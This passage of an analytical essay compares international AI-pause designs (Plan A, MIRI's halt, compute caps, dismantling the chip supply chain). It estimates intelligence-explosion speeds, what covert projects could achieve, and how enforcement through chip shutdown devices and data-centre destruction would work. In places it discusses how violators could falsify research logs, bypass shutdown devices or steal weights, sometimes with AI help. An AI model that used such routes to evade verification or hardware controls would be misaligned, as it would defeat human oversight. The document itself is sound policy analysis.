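If each tenfold increase gave only a 3.5-fold speed-up, the lowest in the AI Futures Project's 80% interval, the last figure would be about two and a half days. All of these times are probably too short, because some experiments and training runs have to run in sequence and take days or weeks however many chips are available. Nobody has tested the relation over a 10,000-fold range, either. But even an explosion that took a month would leave governments very little time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gave a similar example, in which a project a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033.

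How much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, the added chips could turn a fairly manageable situation into a very dangerous one.

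A halt can have the same problem, since a MIRI researcher expects the legal chip market to stay strong under MIRI's draft. If that market doubled the world's stock of chips every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after a ten-year halt. By Davidson's rule, the explosion would then take about three days.

The same rule can show how much compute the parties could add for a given response time, which has to cover noticing a breach, deciding what to do and doing it. If the explosion would take a year with the initial compute, a violator with k times as much needs

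1 ÷ k^0.7 years.

| Response time | Largest increase in a violator's compute |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 7-fold |
| 1 month | 35-fold |
| 1 week | About 290-fold |
| 1 day | About 4,600-fold |

These limits leave no margin for error, and they shrink if permitted AI moves closer to superintelligence. A 10,000-fold increase would require a response within hours.

### Plan A's answer

The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a serious danger and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the agreement collapses, each side should be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing. That would leave the two countries with roughly the compute they had when they signed.

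New American data centres would go in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each would be within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the agreement collapsed, China could seize the American sites, and the Americans running them would be expected to wreck the chips before leaving. The United States could do the same to the Chinese sites. Kokotajlo argues that such seizures would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres in northern Virginia. One of Plan A's co-authors adds that if the sites were farther from the rival, the owner might be able to defend them, or the rival might not bother to attack.

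The chips would also contain shutdown devices. American chips would keep working only while they received coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. Either government could stop the other's chips by withholding its messages, without sending troops. Kokotajlo would use both methods, because someone might find a way around the devices but could not easily move a data centre out of Mongolia.

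Each country would also hold a reserve of chips that it would keep if the agreement collapsed. The reserves would match what the countries had before the agreement, so both governments would know in advance what position a collapse would leave them in. Over time, the countries could add safe but inefficient models to the reserves, along with chips built to run only those models.

The reserve would restore only the balance of chips. Methods published during the slowdown would remain public, and a violator could copy its best model elsewhere before losing its data centres. A race that resumed in 2040 would therefore start with much better AI than the race the agreement interrupted.

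### Would both governments accept it?

China has a reason to sign because, as *Introducing Plan A* notes, it is behind, and an enforced tie would improve its position. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and other countries 45%, but the United States has 80% of the reserves, China 8% and other countries 12%. If the parties destroyed all compute outside the reserves, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

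This makes China's threat to carry out the destruction less credible than America's. It could also tempt an American president to let the agreement fail, since that would restore a tenfold lead. More equal reserves would fix this but give the United States less reason to sign. American officials might object to the existing terms anyway, because China would keep the published methods and whatever it had learned about making chips. Davidson considers Chinese dominance a serious risk if the deal breaks down and nobody destroys the data centres.

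The host countries would have demands of their own. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with interests. Kokotajlo replies that the parties could choose other hosts, and that a country with no AI industry might welcome the money, a share in the data centres and the influence gained by hosting them. That influence would also give the host a way to threaten the chips. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so the Americans would need the cooperation of one of them to deliver heavy equipment by land.

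Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The people who proposed the plan estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments will carry out Plan A or something like it.

### Would it work in a crisis?

Detection would have to be very fast. Davidson warns that if it took several days, the intelligence explosion might be over, or the violator might already have sent the weights and new methods somewhere safe. Publishing research logs in real time would help, but a violator would try to falsify the logs or disable the equipment that records them, perhaps with help from millions of expert-level AI systems.

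The rival would then have to destroy the chips before the owner could protect them. A violator could disable the shutdown devices in advance and fly in troops to hold the sites. Keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres would make this harder. More parties would complicate enforcement further. If Europe caught up and had some data centres near the United States and others near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute.

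Davidson worries most that leaders would decide not to respond to a violation. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace in a nuclear standoff, but under Plan A it would protect the violator. If the United States began an intelligence explosion, China could stop it only by accepting the loss of its own data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

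Kokotajlo wants the cost of destroying data centres to be high, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. Governments would use ordinary diplomacy for lesser breaches and destroy compute only to prevent something worse. He accepts that the threat could fail. A new American president might announce that alignment was good enough and press ahead, and other governments might decide that the danger was too small to justify wrecking their economies. He thinks that would still be better than today's race, because other governments would hold back only if the danger looked fairly small.

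This last step is weak because what counts as a small risk depends on how much a government would lose by acting. Suppose a government considers losing its data centres 2% as bad as a catastrophe in 2031 and 30% as bad in 2038. It should act on a 2% risk of catastrophe in 2031 but would tolerate any risk up to 30% in 2038. The threat would lose force as economies came to depend on AI, just when the chips became more dangerous. A critic who debated the plan with the AI Futures Project also found that the plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute but has no real procedure for making decisions.

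Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide when to attack. If they detected a violation, they would bomb data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make every false alarm dangerous. If the chance of a mistaken attack were 1% each year, the chance of at least one within a decade would be nearly 10%. Friedman likewise warns that deliberately making data centres vulnerable could lead to their seizure or destruction in a false alarm.

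The shutdown devices look like the most promising part of the plan, because a government could switch off chips by withholding the messages for a few days, then resume them. Switching off a research site during an investigation is a far easier decision than sending troops to Mongolia, and a mistake would lose days of work rather than destroy the data centre. The rival would probably switch off chips in return, but both sides could turn them back on. This depends on devices that a hostile state can't bypass, and nobody has built one that both governments would trust.

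### Capping or dismantling compute from the start

The parties could avoid the problem by never building the extra chips. Davidson leans towards an approach like Plan A*, with a ban on new data centres and chip factories at first. If the agreement collapsed, companies would need time to build chips before they could race. The parties could also change course more easily. They can lift the ban if more compute turns out to be safer, but governments that have let data centres grow into a large part of the economy will be very reluctant to tear them down.

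Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still prefers extra chips, partly because nobody can uninvent a method. Better methods would also speed up an intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed. At the 1.44-fold yearly improvement assumed earlier for a halt with a research ban, ten years of progress would make each chip about 38 times as effective. If that helped experiments and training equally, an explosion that once took a year would take about a month, even with no new chips. If methods tripled in efficiency every year, ten years of progress would add more than Plan A's 10,000-fold growth in compute. A cap on chips therefore reduces the danger from a collapse only if the parties also restrain research.

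Others would go further and dismantle the supply chain, destroying the machines that make advanced chips. One advocate argues that a covert project could not then replace its worn-out chips and would find no giant clusters or robot factories to take over. Under Plan A, by contrast, a state that secretly built a superior AI might use it to seize a few per cent of the legal compute. In 2040, 3% of the legal compute would be 300 times the world's total stock in 2030.

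Dismantling would be costly from the first day. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, losing the use of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted would cost about $350 billion a year. A cap at the current level would avoid that loss, though companies would give up the growth they expected. Under either option, governments would make their sacrifice at signing, when political support is presumably strongest. Plan A instead relies on a future leader to make a larger sacrifice within days.

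As a compromise, the parties could start with a cap and raise it only as they proved how quickly they could respond. They could test this by switching off some of each other's research sites without warning. If a drill took a month from alarm to shutdown, growth would have to stay well under 35-fold, based on the table above, and the parties would have to respond faster before they built more.

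## Which design fits which conditions

One of several ways to design a pause is to cap chips and raise the cap only as drills succeed. No published proposal matches whole designs to conditions, so the matches in this section are inferences from the earlier estimates.

Verification is crude if inspectors can count chips and tell whether a data centre is off or only serving approved models. It is fine-grained if they can also tell what a developer is training and by which methods. A covert project is small if it advances at about 1.6% of full speed, the best guess for 500,000 hidden chips in 2029, and large if it advances at 10%. By the power law used earlier, reaching 10% would take about 5 million hidden chips, more than any published estimate. But 500,000 would be enough if the project found a method ten times as efficient and no one else did.

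| Conditions | Length | Transparency | Resumption | Closest design | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude checks, small project | Open-ended, planned for about ten years | Chip counts and locations, little research | After better verification and progress on alignment | MIRI's halt (Plan S), with compute caps as a fallback | Research continues unseen, or a party leaves |
| Crude checks, large project | Six months to two years | Sales and factory records, surprise inspections | At a review, depending on how many chips are still missing | Improvised pause | Time runs out with nothing better ready |
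| Fine checks, small project | About ten years | Most research public | From the start, at 3–10% of full speed | Plan A | Regulators approve something dangerous, or the deal collapses |
| Fine checks, large project | A one-year halt, then ten years | Inspectors see research, the public sees selected results | At 8–10% of full speed, after a search for chips | Plan A with filtered transparency | Someone steals the weights |

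Governments can't tell which row applies to them, because they don't know the size of a project they haven't found. If they plan for a small project and it is actually large, it will make a full year of progress during a ten-year halt. Planning for a large project means searching hard for a year or two first, and governments lose little by doing so if the project turns out to be small.

### Crude checks and a small project

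When inspectors can do little more than count chips, they can enforce a rule that declared chips train nothing, but not a detailed slowdown, because a permitted training run looks much like a forbidden one from outside. Even if dangerous AI is only three months of full-speed work away, a small covert project needs more than 15 years to reach it, so the halt can last about as long as the parties are willing to keep it. The parties would have to reveal where their chips are but almost nothing about how they train models.

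MIRI's proposal and the AI Futures Project's Plan S come closest. But MIRI's full draft needs more than crude checks, because auditors would also have to police research. If they didn't, methods would keep improving. Inspectors could stop declared data centres from using the new methods, but a covert project could use them at once, and everyone else could when the halt ended. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady gains. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump might come with little warning.

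Parties that couldn't agree on a research ban might fall back on compute caps alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" of this kind. Chips would have built-in limits on how much computing they could do and which other chips they could connect to. A registry would track them from factory to user, and governments would control exports and production. The proposal blocks training runs above a threshold but lets development continue below it, so in practice it slows AI progress to a pace that depends on how quickly methods improve.

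Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold when a model matches an older one's test results with less compute. This would work for models the panel can examine, but not for methods a covert project keeps secret. They also say that some of the hardware isn't ready. With about 5 million chips left for research, progress would run at roughly a tenth of full speed, enough to stay ahead of a small covert project even if every new method were public. Staying ahead of a large one would require about 30% of full speed.

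The parties could also dismantle the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave chips in place because they wanted people to be able to keep using today's AI and because they expect strong verification and determined enforcement to be enough.

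Dismantling would also limit what a covert project could ever achieve. If 10% of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, the power law implies that its yearly progress would shrink by about 7.9%. A small project's progress over all future years would then add up to

0.016 ÷ 0.079 ≈ 0.2 years of full-speed work,

or about ten weeks. A halt with perfect tracking of new chips would have the same effect, but dismantling doesn't depend on the tracking. A large project could still make about 15 months of progress. It would also own most of the AI chips left in the world, and nobody else could restart development to keep up with it. Dismantling is therefore a poor choice until inspectors have found most of the hidden chips. It also needs the consent of countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which Friedman expects to bargain hard for their own interests.

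### Crude checks and a large project

Conditions are worst when inspectors can't follow the work in declared data centres and someone may also be running a secret project at a tenth of full speed. That project could reach superintelligence during a long halt, and a slowdown would depend on rules that nobody could check.

A short pause would give the covert project much less, 18 days of full-speed work in six months or about ten weeks in two years. Governments could use the pause to collect sales and factory records, search for undeclared sites and build the monitoring equipment they lack. The nearest published example is the six-month stop in *AI 2040*. Choussat and Khoja's whole-lab inspections could begin during such a pause if both governments allowed them.

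Two years may not be long enough to develop monitoring for declared data centres. The optimistic estimate is one to two years, but Harack and colleagues expect the technology to take five. In five years, a large covert project would make six months of progress, which would be too much if development had stopped three months of progress short of danger.

Preparation would shorten the wait. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up verification technology and define in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky. If developers crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They say this would be impossible unless the government prepares now.

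A badly run pause can also leave everyone worse off. One of Plan A's co-authors warns that it can use up political support and the leader's advantage while the world accumulates more chips. The parties should therefore set a date to review the agreement, mainly to ask how many chips are still missing. If too many are, leaders may face the choice that Scher and colleagues describe, between the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves.

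### Fine-grained checks and a small project

Here the parties have the widest choice. They could publish most research, permit development at between about 3% and 10% of full speed, and still stay ahead of the covert project. This is close to Plan A's ten-year schedule.

*Introducing Plan A* defends this schedule as a middle course. A much slower one would leave more time for the deal to collapse or for a covert project to succeed, which would take somewhat over a decade by the essay's estimate.

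Plan A fails under these conditions if regulators can see a danger but can't respond to it. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, finds that regulators lack the staff, computing power and legal authority to evaluate leading models independently. When Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than a major AI company spends in a week. Under Plan A, outside experts would do much of the analysis. Friedman replies that these experts can supply knowledge but not the authority to enforce a decision, which seems right.

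A halt could work here too, because inspectors who can track workloads can enforce much of a research ban. Crude checks leave that part of MIRI's draft agreement open to violations.

### Fine-grained checks and a large project

Plan A as written doesn't work against a large covert project, because when research is public, the permitted projects would have to run at 16% of full speed just to keep pace with it.

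The parties could first halt for a year and look for hidden chips. Suppose they find half, which cuts the covert project's own speed from 0.1 to about 0.058. Over that year and the next ten, it would make 0.1 + 10 × 0.058 = 0.68 years of progress by itself. Suppose also that the parties use filtered transparency and get four-fifths of their progress from extra compute, so that about 10% leaks. To finish ahead, the permitted projects would need an average pace of

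0.68 ÷ (10 × 0.9) ≈ 7.6% of full speed.

A ten-year schedule at 10% leaves a small margin. Without the search for chips, the minimum would be about 12%, so the schedule would fail.

The design depends heavily on guarding the weights. If someone stole the latest model at the end, the leaked share would rise to about 89% and the minimum pace to 64%.

The AI Futures Project lists filtered transparency among the variants of Plan A that might be easier to agree on politically. It also lists "CERN for AI", a single international project with every other developer kept well behind. One project would be easier to guard than dozens of companies. But Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, worries that international restraint tends to centralise AI development and concentrate power. A single project would do this more than any other design here.

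### The 95%, 50% and 20% estimates

The main dispute is between a halt and Plan A, which differ mainly in when the long stop comes. A halt places it before AI can automate AI research, while Plan A places it once AI matches top experts. One of Plan A's co-authors describes a version of Plan S that falls between them, with a halt of at least three to five years followed by slower development than in Plan A.

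Another co-author puts the odds of a great future at 95% with a well-run ten-year Plan A, 50% with compute caps alone and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's judgements about an unprecedented situation, and people can disagree about what counts as a great future. The co-author gave no figure for an indefinite halt in this comparison, so the estimates can't be used to settle the argument with MIRI.

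The 45-point gap between Plan A and compute caps depends largely on how much AI could speed up safety research. The co-author thinks that solving alignment might take people working at ordinary speed hundreds or thousands of years, and that capable AI systems could do much of this work within a decade. Compute caps would slow that work too. If inspectors could exempt safety work, or if AI systems turned out to be poor at alignment research, the gap would shrink.

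Plan A adds 75 percentage points to the 20% baseline if it lasts, and compute caps add 30. Assuming, as before, that a failed agreement is no better than no slowdown, caps would be the better choice only if they were more than two and a half times as likely to last as Plan A. If Plan A had a 30% chance of lasting, caps would need more than a 75% chance. If Plan A had a 50% chance, caps would be the worse choice even if they were certain to last.

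The comparison depends even more on whether governments run Plan A well. If there is an even chance that they run it badly, and a badly run Plan A is as dangerous as a race, its expected gain falls to 37.5 points. Caps then need to be only a quarter more likely to last, which seems quite possible for a rule that requires less judgement.

### The case for a halt

Supporters of a halt doubt that governments can run Plan A well. One reader of the AI Futures Project's comparison described Plan S as a simple rule against training new AI until there is very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Under Plan A, officials would have to keep deciding which systems and methods were safe while companies kept their momentum. The reader thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments become much better than they are now. The reader also thinks several years without new models would help change AI companies'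 habits.

Human cloning and, as a looser precedent, nuclear power show that societies can hold back a technology for decades, but neither offered a government the kind of advantage over its rivals that superintelligence might.

A halt also leaves covert projects few new methods to copy. It stops development at an easily recognised point, before AI can automate research. Scher and colleagues argue that stopping later would be harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

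Critics reply that a halt only postpones the hard decisions. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a 2026 discussion, one participant argued that politics was moving towards a halt and that campaigners should use this momentum. Another answered that no halt could last forever and the world would later face the same choices with a stronger China. The co-author who described the in-between version of Plan S agrees that its first phase is simpler and harder to get wrong. But if governments ever want to restart, they will need regulators who can tell safe development from dangerous development.

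Carlsmith similarly argues that the most extreme shutdowns focus on stopping dangerous work and can neglect the harder task of permitting the safety research that the stop is meant to make time for. MIRI answers that AI systems may not help much with that research. Early human-level systems might be unable to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. Both would have to be trustworthy or safely contained, and Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could be confident of this. If they are right, Plan A takes extra risk for little benefit.

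The two sides also disagree about which agreement is more likely to break down. The co-author who prefers Plan A guesses, without being confident, that a halt would be less stable, because the better AI developed under Plan A could supply technology that stabilises the deal. A critic expects Plan A to be less stable, since it goes past the obvious stopping point and takes everyone closer to danger.

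If a deal collapsed after three years, researchers would probably know more about alignment under Plan A, while a halt that also limited chips would leave less computing power for the race that followed. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether a faster intelligence explosion would be much more dangerous, since the risk also depends on what people have learned about aligning AI. That is a fair point, but this knowledge would help little if nobody had time to apply it.

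### Does a small covert project gain more from a halt?

An AI Futures Project author suggested that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot under Plan S, because nobody else would be making progress. The project would have a thousandth as many chips as open research in 2029. By the power law, it would be 6³ = 216 times slower than that research.

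| | Ten-year halt | Ten-year slowdown at 10% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project's progress | 17 days | 5 months |
| Permitted projects' progress | None | 12 months |
| Covert project's position | 17 days ahead | 7 months behind |

The slowdown column assumes that research is public and that 38% of progress leaks. The slowdown leaves the covert project in a weaker relative position, but the project makes about nine times as much progress as it would under the halt. The slowdown therefore looks better if the main fear is that a rival will dominate the world. The halt looks better if the main fear is that someone will lose control of a dangerous system or use one to make a biological weapon.

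A lead of 17 days matters only if development stopped within 17 days of danger. The author imagined a more successful project, whose methods became 10 to 100 times as efficient over about ten years. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, the whole industry would take two to four years to make the same gain. Open research would have to improve methods about 45 to 90 times as fast to make that gain in 17 days of full-speed work. An intelligence explosion might do this, but that is a strong assumption.

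A large covert project would threaten both designs. In ten years it would make one year of progress under the halt and nearly 1.4 years under the slowdown, where the permitted projects would make one. The fear of covert projects is therefore a weak reason to prefer Plan A to a halt. The stronger reasons are the risk of breakdown and the help that better AI might give with alignment.

### Political objections

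Friedman's central objection to Plan A is that being able to monitor a deal doesn't mean governments can agree on it. The plan would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, which makes it attractive to China and hard for the United States to accept. An agreement that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment. Better monitoring can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about who benefits from the deal.

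The other designs have the same problem. A halt or a compute cap would tend to freeze the American lead, and Plan A would mostly erase it. Friedman also argues that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly able to direct its industry and China open to independent audits.

Whether any deal is possible depends partly on how dangerous leaders think a race is. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that builds superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of extinction, compared with 60% if its rival gets there first and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, racing too can make sense. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 points to the risk. Count extinction as zero and a world led by one's own country as 1. Holding back is then better if a shared world is worth more than

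0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56.

Many governments might accept that. But if they thought racing alone carried only a 10% risk and going slowly a 5% risk, a shared world would have to be worth at least 0.95, and few would accept. This is a reason to take seriously Friedman's point that Chinese leaders could understand the argument about AI risk and still prefer their own less capable AI.

The critic who debated the AI Futures Project concluded that Plan A isn't a real bargain because it lacks a decision procedure. China might trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did. The sign of an AI emergency might also be a panel of experts who disagree, rather than a missile launch on radar.

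One of the plan's authors replied that even unstructured bargaining would improve on the present race. That addresses whether the deal would be worth having, but not whether a cautious government would sign it. The problem affects MIRI's halt less at first, because requests for dangerous training runs are refused by default, but it returns when one side wants to restart.

The critic also doubted that China would feel a need for a deal, because the American lead in models was perhaps eight months and China led in electricity, batteries, robots and much else. The author agreed that this would weaken China's motive, but said the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

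Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both China and the United States at present. It says China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Whole-lab inspection, total research transparency and the requirement in MIRI's draft that developers submit training code all conflict with China's position as Chatham House describes it.

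Counting chips and switching them off doesn't require access to weights or code, so this objection is weakest against the crudest agreements. Cankaya's design for checking workloads might also avoid it, since the owner keeps the data and inspectors get only an agreed answer. Chatham House thinks a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when governments have more to lose by failing to cooperate than by cooperating. If so, they would probably begin with an improvised pause, and would move to a better design faster if the equipment for it already existed.

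Some opponents object to being monitored by any government. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to one such critic by comparing Plan A's chip rules to American rules for controlled medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. The essay's guess is that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. This is a good answer to worries about registering chips, but it is less reassuring about the critic's main concern, that inspectors could read what people ask their AI systems.

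Friedman proposes narrow first steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres. Scher and colleagues also propose stages, from confidence-building measures to the full halt. Small steps are easier to agree on and would improve verification, but developers may automate AI research before the steps are complete.
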